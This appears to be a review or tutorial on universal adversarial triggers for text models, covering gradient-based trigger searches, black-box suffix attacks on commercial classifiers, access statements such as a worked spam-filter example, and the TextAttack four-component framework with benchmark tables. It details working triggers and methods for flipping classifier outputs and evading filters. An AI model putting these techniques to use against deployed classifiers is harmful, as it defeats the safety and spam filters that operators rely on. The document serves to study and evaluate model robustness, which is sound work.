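# Universal adversarial perturbations on text: white-box token attacks and how to describe, measure and compare them

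## What a universal perturbation on text is

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a machine-learning model err on most of the inputs it is applied to. On text, the change is usually a short string, called a trigger, that the attacker adds to every input.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, built a universal perturbation for a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. Their trigger is "zoning tapping fiennes". With those three words in front, the classifier labels a review that calls a film "thoroughly delightful" negative, and does the same to a review that compares its film to a dream. The words express no opinion (the third is an actor's surname), and nobody picked them to suit either review. "Universal" in this literature means that a perturbation works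 on most inputs, not all. This trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, so roughly three in ten still got the right label.

### Tokens, loss and gradient

The classifier first splits a review into tokens, which are words here but can be characters or pieces of words in other models. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a stored vector of numbers, called its embedding. The model does arithmetic on the embeddings of the review's tokens to compute a probability for each label.

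The loss is a single number measuring how badly those probabilities fit a chosen label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on that label. Suppose the model gives a glowing review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The loss is about 0.1 against the label "positive" and about 2.3 against "negative". Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss against the right label. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text to lower the loss against a wrong label.

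The gradient helps the attacker choose which adjustment to try. For each coordinate of an embedding, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that coordinate moved slightly. On an image, the attacker could nudge every pixel in the helpful direction. But text doesn't allow such small changes, because no word lies one percent of the way from "zoning" to "tapping". The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists this discreteness as one of the two main difficulties of attacking language models, along with the need to preserve the text's meaning.

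Whether a perturbation preserves meaning matters because it affects whether a changed prediction counts as an error. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. If the modification also changes the correct answer, the model has made no mistake. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, give the example of turning "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie", which should change the label. This is why Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their film-review trigger. Without such a ban, an attack can lower accuracy easily. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, put "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews, without any search, and accuracy dropped from 0.91 to 0.38. It is debatable how much of that drop reflects model error.

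An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. When a model classifies a single film review as positive or negative, the two are the same because there is only one wrong label. They differ when the model has three or more labels, or when it answers by picking out a phrase.

### From one input to most inputs

Most attacks on text are input-specific: the attacker computes a new change for each input. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. In an item about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township, they replaced the last letter of "mood" with a capital P, and the output changed from World, at 57%, to Science/Technology, at 95%. To change the label of an item about the British politician Gordon Brown to Business, they replaced a different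 letter in a different word ("oBposition"). There is no reason to expect the capital P to change the second item's label, so the attacker has to use the model again to compute a new change. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the term in work on images, explains that an input-specific attack solves a new optimisation problem for every input, while a universal attack only has to add a perturbation the attacker has already computed.

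In symbols, the input-specific, targeted attacker who adds tokens wants a string $s$ such that $f(s;x)=\tilde{y}$ for one given text $x$. The universal version that Wallace and colleagues set out is, in slightly lighter notation than theirs,

$$\arg\min_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[L\big(f(s;x),\,\tilde{y}\big)\Big]$$

In the formula, $x$ is one input, such as a review, as a sequence of tokens, and $s$ is the trigger. The semicolon joins the two end to end, with the trigger in front here, though the attacker can also put it at the end. The model is $f$, so $f(s;x)$ is its output on the review with the trigger attached. The target label $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $L$ is the loss of that output against $\tilde{y}$. $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ averages the loss over inputs drawn from a distribution $D$, and $\arg\min$ gives the trigger that makes this average smallest.

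That average is the only change from the input-specific attack. The attacker cannot average over every possible film review, so they use a sample and hope that the result carries over to other reviews. Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of each dataset and measured success on another. The choice of $D$ also limits the claim. For film reviews, they searched on positive ones, because a review already classified as negative needs no attack, and success on them does not guarantee success on restaurant reviews.

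The average loss is also only a proxy for the number of errors, which is what the attacker wants to increase. A review on which the model gives the target label a probability of 0.001 contributes a loss of about 6.9, ten times as much as a review at 0.5, so a search may focus on a few reviews whose labels it is unlikely to change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead call a perturbation universal if it changes the label with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the attacker sets $\delta$. Wallace and colleagues set no such threshold for text, so a paper could call a trigger "universal" whether it works on 95% of inputs or 45%.

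The untargeted objective runs the other way, pushing the loss against the correct label up. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, use it against small language models that do classification by scoring answer words such as "yes" and "no". They look for the suffix $\delta$ (a string this time, not the threshold above) that achieves

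$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CalCE}(x,\delta,y)\right]$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ its correct label. CalCE is a cross-entropy with a correction: it subtracts the loss that the same answer word would get if the model saw no question at all. Some models lean towards "yes" whatever the question, and without the correction this leaning would blur the effect of the suffix. The untargeted attacker needs the correct label of every example in the sample. The targeted objective contains no $y$, only $\tilde{y}$.

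Published definitions differ on this point too. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Wallace and colleagues require a specific prediction, whereas Behjati and colleagues, who studied text classifiers, require only a significant drop in accuracy. A string that significantly lowers accuracy without causing the specific prediction meets only the second definition.

### Universality, access and format

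The best-known example, "zoning tapping fiennes", is universal, its makers had the model's weights, and it consists of tokens. These properties don't have to occur together, so a claim about an attack should specify how many inputs one change applies to, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker changes.

A white-box attack that edits tokens need not be universal. Ebrahimi and colleagues had full access to their classifier and edited tokens (characters, in their case), but they made each edit, such as the capital P in "mood", for a single article.

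The attacker's access to the model can also vary independently. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most send it queries. In *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) found editing rules that apply to any text sample and insert fewer than five changes resembling misspellings. The rules use no gradients, training data or other information from the method under attack. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) provide better quantified evidence in *FlipJev*. They attacked Jev, a commercial model whose weights are not public and which answers a developer's fixed question about a document by returning probabilities instead of text. Using only those probabilities, they found one suffix for each of nine datasets. Together, the suffixes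 flipped the correct answer on 114 of 264 documents (43%) not used in the search. A neutral note in the same position flipped none, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

The attack in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (Gao and Oates, 2019) is white-box and universal, but it adds no tokens. Gao and Oates computed one small vector and added it to the embedding of every token in every input. On film-review sentences, this cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 0.929 to 0.585 at the largest size they tried, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0.931. An outsider who can only submit text cannot apply this vector, because it changes numbers inside the model. Gao and Oates also used the vector to choose word substitutions, but these depend on the sentence, so the change to the text is no longer fixed across inputs.

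Their paper also uses "universal" in a stricter sense than the others. They call the vector "token-agnostic", meaning it is the same for every token. One of their baselines learns a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. This baseline would count as universal in the ordinary sense, since "the" gets the same vector in every review, but it isn't token-agnostic.

Some attacks are neither universal nor white-box. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) score the tokens of each text to find those the prediction depends on, then make small character edits to them. They do this without access to the model's internals. The edits lowered the accuracy of one type of word-level classifier by 68% on average.

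The access an attacker needs also depends on the stage of the attack. Wallace and colleagues' attack is called "white-box" because they needed the model's weights to search for the trigger. Once they had found it, anyone could paste it into a review without access to the weights.

In principle, a universal string can never do better on a document than the best string tailored to it, because a search on that document could have found the universal string too. In practice, searches are finite and may miss the best string. Liu and colleagues also ran a separate search for each of 180 documents and flipped 32% of them, fewer than the 43% flipped by the shared suffixes. The shared searches used more computation, so this doesn't prove that universal attacks are stronger, but it suggests that one long search can beat many short ones.

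### Across inputs and across models

Universality means that an attack works on new inputs to the same model, and transfer means that it works on a model the attacker did not use to build it. Papers sometimes use "generalises" for both properties, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished them by calling perturbations with both properties "doubly universal". An attack can also transfer without being universal. In the general recipe that NIST describes, an attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the real target, and the example does not have to work on more than one input.

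The results of Soor and colleagues show how loosely the two are connected. They learned a four-token suffix on one small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and tried it on others. On a paraphrase detection task, the suffix lowered accuracy by 0.28 on Qwen2-1.5B and by 0.45 on Phi-1.5, which the search had not used. On yes/no reading questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.16 on Qwen2-1.5B but only 0.01 on Phi-1.5. When the prompt included four worked examples, the paraphrase loss on Phi-1.5 disappeared. Whether the suffix transferred between these two models therefore depended on the task and the prompt style.

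When a model handles many tasks, the question can also change while the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues report that their best suffix, found with a question about computer science papers, flipped 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets, each with its own question. The mean over all 72 pairings of a suffix with a dataset other than its own was 18%.

### Why a fixed trigger matters

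The practical worry is that universal triggers can be copied. Finding "zoning tapping fiennes" took a gradient search and access to the classifier's weights, but using it only requires typing it. Wallace and colleagues point out that once a trigger circulates, even people who could never have computed it can use it, and Arockiaraj and colleagues call such attacks dangerous for the same reason. An input-specific attack doesn't spread this way, because other people would need the method and the access it requires.

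Using a fixed string is also a weakness, because a defender who has seen it can search for it. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* notes that the word sequences from this early work are meaningless, which makes them easy for a person to spot.

Apart from their use to attackers, universal perturbations are interesting because they can reveal general patterns in a model's behaviour. The Soweto item started at 57%, so its misspelling may show only that one article was close to a boundary. A string that works on most inputs cannot depend on the details of any one of them, so its success must come from a general pattern. Wallace and colleagues found a clear case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the pairs that do follow as contradictions.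 "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to rely on it.

Because "nobody" is a negation, adding it might really change the correct answer. That is less plausible for "championship", which cut accuracy on the same kind of pair from about 90% to below 1% on all three models tested. Other triggers are harder to interpret. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is evidence that the film classifier has some similar tendency, but the words give little clue to what it is.

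## Stating what the attacker knows and controls

Two people can test the same model for triggers and reach opposite results because one had more access or computing power. To guard against this, the tester should write an access statement, a short paragraph setting out what the imagined attacker knows, what they can change, and how much computing or querying they can use. The tester should write it before the search starts, because a statement written afterwards tends to describe whatever access was convenient.

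Unstated differences in access have misled researchers. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that had less access. In one case, *SoK* gave the older attack a surrogate (a model the attacker can inspect and use in place of the target), and the attack then did well enough to overturn the newer paper's claim.

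Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, give a usable checklist called FAIL. "Features" are the parts of the input the attacker can read, in the form the model receives them. "Algorithm" covers the type of model, the training method and the learned parameters. "Instances" are the training examples the attacker holds, and "leverage" is the set of features they can modify. A budget, such as a maximum number of queries, is added to these four. Many of the paper's examples concern malware detectors, so the list has no entries for tokenizers or prompts, and anyone testing text models has to add them.

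### What "white-box" bundles together

A tester who has a model's weights usually has several other things too. A real attacker may have only some of these, so the statement should list each one.

An attacker who has the model's weights and architecture (the layout of its computation) can run the model on their own machine as often as they like. A forward pass runs the model from input to output. To get gradients, the attacker also runs a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input.

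Access to the tokenizer matters because the search selects tokens, but the attacker submits text, which the target's tokenizer converts back into tokens. If the search selects "zon" and "ing", for example, the tokenizer may encode them as the single token "zoning", and the model then receives a different sequence from the one the search tested. An attacker who has the tokenizer can check for this.

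When a language model does the classifying, the developer also wraps each input in a prompt template that contains instructions and sometimes worked examples. The template can determine whether an attack works. Worked examples in the prompt cancelled the effect of Soor and colleagues' suffix on Phi-1.5's paraphrase detection. An attacker who guesses the template wrongly may end up with a trigger that fails on the prompt the developer uses.

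A universal search normally also needs a sample of typical inputs to average the loss over. For their reading-comprehension triggers, Wallace and colleagues used 2,000 examples held out from the target's own training dataset, which is better data than most outsiders would have. But in a text-generation experiment, they left the users' inputs out of the search and got similar results.

Authors disagree about what else a white-box attacker knows. *Divided We Fall* (2025) includes full knowledge of the training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) includes the architecture, the weights and any defence, but only the distribution of the random numbers a defence draws while running, not their values.

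Papers disagree about whether "white-box" and "black-box" imply that the attacker knows a defence exists. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) objects to papers that claim white-box security against an attacker unaware that a defence exists. It argues that any serious attacker would consider the possibility, and that even a black-box attacker may know a defence is in place. *Divided We Fall*, however, defines black-box attackers as ignorant of any defence. Because the terms are ambiguous on this point, the statement has to name the defence and specify whether the attacker knows about it.

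### What the attacker can write, and where

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses "testing data control" for the ability to alter what a deployed model receives. For text, this needs more detail because attackers may control all or only part of the input. A spammer writes the whole body of an e-mail, while someone who edits a web page that a question-answering system reads controls the passage but not the question.

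The trigger's position also matters. Wallace and colleagues searched for reading-comprehension triggers at the front of the paragraph and then moved them to the end. Many still worked, and the success rate on "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. A tester can't count on a trigger working at the end, though, because if a system reads only the first few hundred tokens of a long document, the trigger never reaches the model.

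Suciu and colleagues point out that the parts of the input an attacker can't change may cancel out the effect of the parts they can. For example, a spam filter that also considers the sender's reputation could block a message whose text has fooled its language model. The statement should therefore make clear whether the test covers only the text model or the whole filter.

### Building a trigger and using it

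A universal attacker needs the model, or a substitute for it, only while building the trigger. Wallace and colleagues point out that the attacker then needs no access to the target beyond some way of getting text to it. The access statement should therefore describe the access needed to build the trigger separately from the access needed to use it.

Not every universal attack divides this way. Gao and Oates's embedding vector requires access to the inside of the model at both stages.

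An attacker can also combine several kinds of access when building a trigger. Wallace and colleagues used the weights of one reading-comprehension model to find a trigger for "why" questions, which succeeded 49.7% of the time on a second model with different embeddings. They then deleted tokens from the trigger, querying the second model to find the best shorter version, and success rose to 72.9%. The second model can fairly be called a black box because they never used its gradients, but an attacker unable to query it could not have made this improvement.

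### From full weights to labels only

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers into three groups by what they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge of it, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate). Black-box attackers have little or no knowledge of it. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between, so they might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the model and its parameters but not the training data.

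Taken literally, this makes anyone who downloads a model with public weights and private data a gray-box attacker, even though that person can compute every gradient. The same document's chapter on evasion attacks describes white-box access as full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, without mentioning data. This is closer to how Wallace and colleagues use the term. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) uses "grey-box" in nearly the reverse sense, for an attacker who knows a classifier's rules but not their weights.

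Black-box access also has levels, which depend on what the model returns. Vassilev and colleagues separate score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. *Learning to Attack* (2020) adds blind attacks, which use no output at all. Suya and colleagues add the common case in which a service returns scores for only the few most likely labels.

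| What the attacker gets from the target | Usual name | What it permits in a search for a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and tokenizer | White-box (gray-box for NIST if the training data is missing) | Gradients estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary at once; the attacker then runs the model to check the best candidates |
| A probability for every label | Score-based | Comparing candidates by their average loss, at one query per candidate per input |
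| Probabilities for the top few labels | Top-k | The same, as long as the label of interest stays on the list |
| The label only | Decision-based | Counting how many labels in a sample flip, with no guidance until the first one does |
| Nothing | Blind | Trying a trigger built on another model |

Without gradients, finding a universal perturbation takes many queries. A single step of the search, trying 100 candidate tokens in one position on 50 e-mails, takes 5,000. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but such counts usually refer to an attack on one input. The search can still be feasible, since Liu and colleagues found their universal suffixes for Jev from probabilities alone.

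Survey figures suggest that testers would be more realistic to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries than a moderate number. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 36.5% reported that outsiders could make no queries to their model, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% or so set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box attack papers in their comparison assumed.

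The table ranks access by the information it provides, and published attacks don't always perform in that order. Suya and colleagues adapted an image attack to use the probability of the top label, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. An attacker with more information can always ignore some of it, so the result reflects how little work had gone into attacks that use the top label's probability.

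### Learning from gradients in advance

Some methods compute gradients beforehand, and the usual white-box and black-box labels fit them badly. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained a source model to detect toxic language, using a public dataset of 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They attacked it with HotFlip, the white-box method of Ebrahimi and colleagues for replacing characters, and recorded every replacement. Then they trained a second network to read a sentence and predict which character HotFlip would replace, and with what. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of another procedure.

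The distilled attacker takes 12 milliseconds per replacement on a graphics card and needs no gradients. Its best version changed the source model's prediction after 5.05 replacements on average, compared with 56 for random replacement. Two versions of HotFlip needed 4.6 and 4.5 replacements, but took 19 and 39 times as long per attack.

Gil and colleagues then tried their distilled attacker on Google's Perspective API, a closed service that returns the probability that a comment is toxic. On 136 toxic comments, the average probability fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% lost the label "toxic". They labelled comments above 0.7 as toxic and those between 0.3 and 0.7 as uncertain, so the 42% includes comments that only became uncertain. In a test of another version of the attacker, human annotators judged 87.6% of attacked sentences toxic, against 89.8% of unaltered toxic sentences.

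The attack was black-box with respect to Perspective, and nearly blind, because the attacker used Perspective's scores only to measure the result. But it required full access to a source model trained on similar data released by Google's parent company. The attacker also used the source model during the attack on Perspective, replacing characters until the source model's probability fell below 0.5. The attack is input-specific, so other people could reuse only the network, which they would have to run on every new text.

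*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removes the backward pass from the attack. It uses a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes partway through a forward pass. In tests on open-weight language models, this made attacks faster but lowered their success rate in many settings.

This attack still requires white-box access. The attacker must read the hidden states, which an ordinary user of a closed model never sees, and needs true gradients to fit the formula. When attacking through tokens, the attacker also needs the exact loss of each candidate to choose among them. A change of model, layer, objective or type of prompt may mean fitting the formula again. The formula saves computation, so an access statement should record the saving under the budget.

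### What a white-box result proves

If a white-box search finds a trigger that works on new inputs, the model has a weakness. Anyone with the model can check this without trusting the search method, by adding the trigger and counting the errors. The result doesn't show that an outsider could have found the trigger, but there is some reason to worry that they could. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* reports from experience that schemes that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too. This is only a tendency, and it was observed in defences for image classifiers.

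A failed search proves much less than a successful one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers, and a search that tries a million of them has covered one in 27 million. Gradients help the attacker choose which to try, but some defences make the gradients useless without removing the weakness, so the search stalls and the model looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-tested defences under the conditions their makers had set and found the original evaluations inadequate. Mistakes in the code can also make a model look robust. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called Sabre that broke after a single line of code was corrected. A search may also fail because its budget was too small.

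The makers of the Sabre defense argued that attacks without gradients were out of scope. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* replies that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and look only at the loss, so white-box access includes black-box access. A tester who claims to have given the attacker the weights should therefore run gradient-free searches as well.

A common argument for white-box testing is that protection which holds under harsh conditions should also hold under milder ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, uses this argument to justify assuming white-box access, which it calls highly unrealistic. The argument works only if the attacks make good use of that access. The study considers three gradient-based methods, and a model could resist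 all three and still fall to an attack that ignores gradients.

### Whether white-box access is realistic

Most outsiders can't get the weights of a closed model, and critics think that tests that assume they can exaggerate the danger. The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports them, although it dates from 2023, covers all kinds of AI, and counts a model with millions of users the same as a prototype because each respondent described one project. Outsiders had no access to the model in 75.5% of cases, and the model was public in 7.7%. A white-box evasion attack requires access to both the model and its inputs, and outsiders had both in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% when access to the model wasn't required.

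Critics also doubt that attackers would bother to compute gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese reported finding no real incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that stemmed from adversarial examples. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the group also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages and found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

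This is good evidence about how attackers behaved, but it is less relevant to universal triggers than to other gradient attacks, because pasting in a string that somebody else computed is also a simple tactic. These sources don't show that criminals have adopted it, and whether they would is an open question.

Some models that look closed have public parts. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned a third party's model, which means training it further on their own data. If the original weights are public, the attacker can study them. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) examines text classifiers in this situation, where the attacker has white-box access to the public "teacher" model and can make a limited number of queries to the private "student" built on it. Companies can also ship weights inside a product. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine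 Learning* (2016) gives the example of models on smartphones, which an attacker may be able to reverse engineer. Phishing classifiers that run on the user's own device are similarly exposed.

If no part of the target is public, the attacker can train a surrogate on similar data and hope that the trigger transfers. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who evaded ProofPoint's e-mail protection system by training a model to imitate it and using what they learned against the real system. This was a demonstration and did not lead to attacks in the wild. Transfer is unreliable, so a tester should measure it on each target.

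The best reply to the objection that white-box access is unrealistic is that a model's owner already has the weights. Vassilev and colleagues give worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. The owner may, however, spend money on weaknesses that no outsider would ever find. A second test that assumes less access can show how much protection comes from keeping the weights secret.

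### An access statement for a spam filter

Suppose a company wants to know whether one fixed string could get spam past its filter. The figures below are invented, but the statement could read:

> The test covers the filter's text model, which labels each e-mail as spam or legitimate, but not the separate checks on links and the sender's reputation. While building the trigger, the attacker has the model's weights, architecture, tokenizer and vocabulary, and can compute gradients. They know that the filter strips out formatting and passes the first 512 tokens of the body to the model, with no prompt template. They have not seen the model's training data, but they hold 2,000 recent spam e-mails from outside it that the model labels correctly. The tester keeps another 1,000 such e-mails for measuring success. While using the trigger, the sender has no access to the model and receives no answer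 from the filter. They can insert the same five tokens at the start of every e-mail's body, but cannot change how the filter prepares the text. The budget is 24 hours on one graphics card for a search with gradients, and another 24 hours for a search without them.

This attacker is gray-box under NIST's general definition, because they lack the training data, but white-box as Wallace and colleagues use the term. The statement is clear without either word. To test the same filter against an outsider, the company would replace the second paragraph with one saying that the attacker has a surrogate trained on public spam, a guess at the tokenizer, and 100 queries to the real filter that return only a label.

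## Describing an attack by its components

Two attackers with the same access can run different attacks. One might swap words for synonyms until the model's label for one review changes, while the other looks for one string to put in front of every review. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) proposes describing an attack by four components: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The paper also introduces a software library of the same name that assembles attacks from these components, and uses it to rebuild 16 published attacks.

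The goal function checks the model's output to determine whether the attack has succeeded. It also scores each candidate text to guide the search before any candidate succeeds. The transformation produces edited versions of a text, for example every version that swaps one word for a synonym. The constraints exclude invalid versions, such as those that replace a noun with a verb. The search method determines which of the remaining versions to try on the model and which to edit further.

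### One attack in four parts

For example, TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT-based sentiment classifier went from 99% positive to 100% negative.

The goal here is to make the model predict any wrong label. The score is one minus the probability of the correct label, so the original sentence scores 0.01.

The transformation replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in a word embedding space. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "fast" and "slow" close together, because they occur in similar contexts. TextFooler therefore uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push other related words apart.

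Several constraints then filter the candidates. The new word must lie within a set distance of the old one and be the same part of speech. The edited sentence must stay close to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector meant to capture its meaning. Stop words, such as "by" and "the", cannot be replaced.

The search method is greedy search with word importance ranking. It deletes each word in turn, measures how much the score changes, and ranks the words from largest change to smallest. It then takes the words in that order, tries the permitted replacements for each, and keeps the one with the highest score, stopping when the label flips or no words are left. In the example, the label flipped after one replacement.

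An attacker can change one of these parts and keep the rest. For example, they can use the same search, transformation and constraints with a different goal function to try to change every word of a translation model's output.

A usable description of an attack has to include its thresholds as well as the names of its components. The library's versions of BAE and BERT-Attack both take replacement words from BERT, rank words by importance and require a minimum sentence similarity. But that minimum is 0.936 in BAE and 0.2 in BERT-Attack, so BERT-Attack can accept sentences that BAE would reject.

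### What can fill each component

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021, revised 2024) surveys the literature using the same four components. Attacks on classifiers are mostly either targeted or untargeted. Attacks on models that write text have no standard set of goals. An attacker may want to lower the quality of a translation by some measure, force a particular word into it, or make the model slow.

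Whether an edit is acceptable depends on the attack's constraints. In one of the survey's examples, changing "100F" to "102F" in "Save me it's over 100F" made a translation model write "22C" in German. This edit is acceptable if the text only has to look unsuspicious, but not if it has to keep its meaning, because the temperature has changed. Replacing "over" with "above" would have kept the meaning.

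Most transformations replace tokens, and fewer insert, delete, merge or reorder them. The replacements can be typing errors, lookalike characters, dictionary synonyms, neighbours in an embedding space, or words that a language model predicts from the context. Allowing any token as a replacement is effective but tends to ruin the text's grammar and meaning, so word-level attacks rarely do it. That damage matters less for a trigger, because the search replaces only words the attacker added.

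A search method needs a way to rank candidates. It can run the model on each one, which is exact but slow, or estimate each candidate's effect from a gradient. As a compromise, it can use the gradient to make a shortlist and run the model only on that. The search may then work through the words in order of importance, or use beam search, which keeps several promising texts at once. Genetic algorithms and particle swarms instead improve a whole population of candidate texts.

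Constraints usually protect readability or meaning, or limit the distance from the original, but Roth and colleagues found some that help the attacker. One permits a character edit only if the result is not in the model's vocabulary. It allows "chair" to become "chbir", which a word-level model treats as unknown, but not "chain". An attack with more constraints is therefore not always harder to carry out.

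Sources also differ on where one component ends and another begins. Morris and colleagues count HotFlip's use of gradients as part of its transformation, since it uses the gradient to propose replacement words. The survey treats gradients as a way for the search method to score candidates. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the attacker's need for the model's weights may appear under either component.

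### The case against sorting whole attacks

Earlier surveys sorted attacks by the size of the unit they edit, the attacker's goal, the access they need or the task they target. Roth and colleagues argue that these categories exaggerate the differences between attacks, because many attacks differ in a single component and a trivial change can move an attack to another category. For instance, if TextFooler's goal function accepted only one chosen wrong label, the attack would move from "untargeted" to "targeted" even though the rest of its design stayed the same.

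The 16 attacks in TextAttack often share components. Eight of them use greedy search with word importance ranking, and six draw their replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. The black-box character attack of Gao and colleagues (2018) and the later TextBugger make the same four kinds of character edit and use the same type of search. They differ mainly in their constraints. The first limits the number of character edits, while TextBugger requires the sentence to keep a similar meaning.

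A description of an attack still needs to state what access to the model it requires, even though access is a poor way to classify attacks. Replacing one way of ranking words with another may take a few lines of code, but if the new ranking uses gradients, most outsiders can no longer run the attack, which matters a great deal to whoever is defending the model.

The scheme also doesn't cover every attack. The survey sets aside methods that train a second model to write adversarial texts, because the four components don't apply to them in a straightforward way. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing token-modification attacks by the four components and treating generative attacks separately.

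### Changing only the search

Separating an attack into components should let a researcher vary one, hold the others fixed and learn something that a comparison of whole attacks would hide. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) did this for search in *Searching for a Search Method*. They pointed out that researchers proposing a new search method often changed the transformation or constraints at the same time. Jin and colleagues, for example, compared TextFooler with a genetic-algorithm attack that filtered its candidates differently.

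The transformation and constraints together determine the search space, the set of edited texts that an attack may use:

$$S(x)=\{x'\in T(x) : C_j(x,x')\text{ holds for every } j\}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $T(x)$ is the set of versions the transformation can produce, and each $C_j$ is a constraint that compares an edited version $x'$ with the original. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible substitutes, there are $(T+1)^W-1$ edited versions before the constraints remove any. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has about $6.7\times10^{20}$ edited versions, too many to try them all.

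Yoo and colleagues fixed three search spaces. One took replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings, one from HowNet (a database that breaks words into units of meaning) and one from WordNet (a lexical database). Each had its own constraints on meaning and grammar, with similarity thresholds of 0.9. They ran every search method in every space against BERT and an LSTM (an older type of network), using Yelp reviews, film reviews and sentence pairs for natural language inference. They also corrected the genetic and particle swarm methods, whose original code could combine two texts into a third without checking it against the constraints.

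The table gives their results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each cell shows the attack success rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Greedy search over all words | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
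| Beam search, keeping 8 texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Changing the search method within one search space moves the success rate by at most 24 points. Keeping the method and switching from embedding neighbours to HowNet raises it by at least 42 points. The difference is smaller between HowNet and WordNet (18 to 38 points) and between embedding neighbours and WordNet (21 to 28 points). Particle swarm search with HowNet beats the genetic algorithm with embedding neighbours by 59 points, but most of that gap comes from the search space, since the gap is 7 points when both methods use HowNet.

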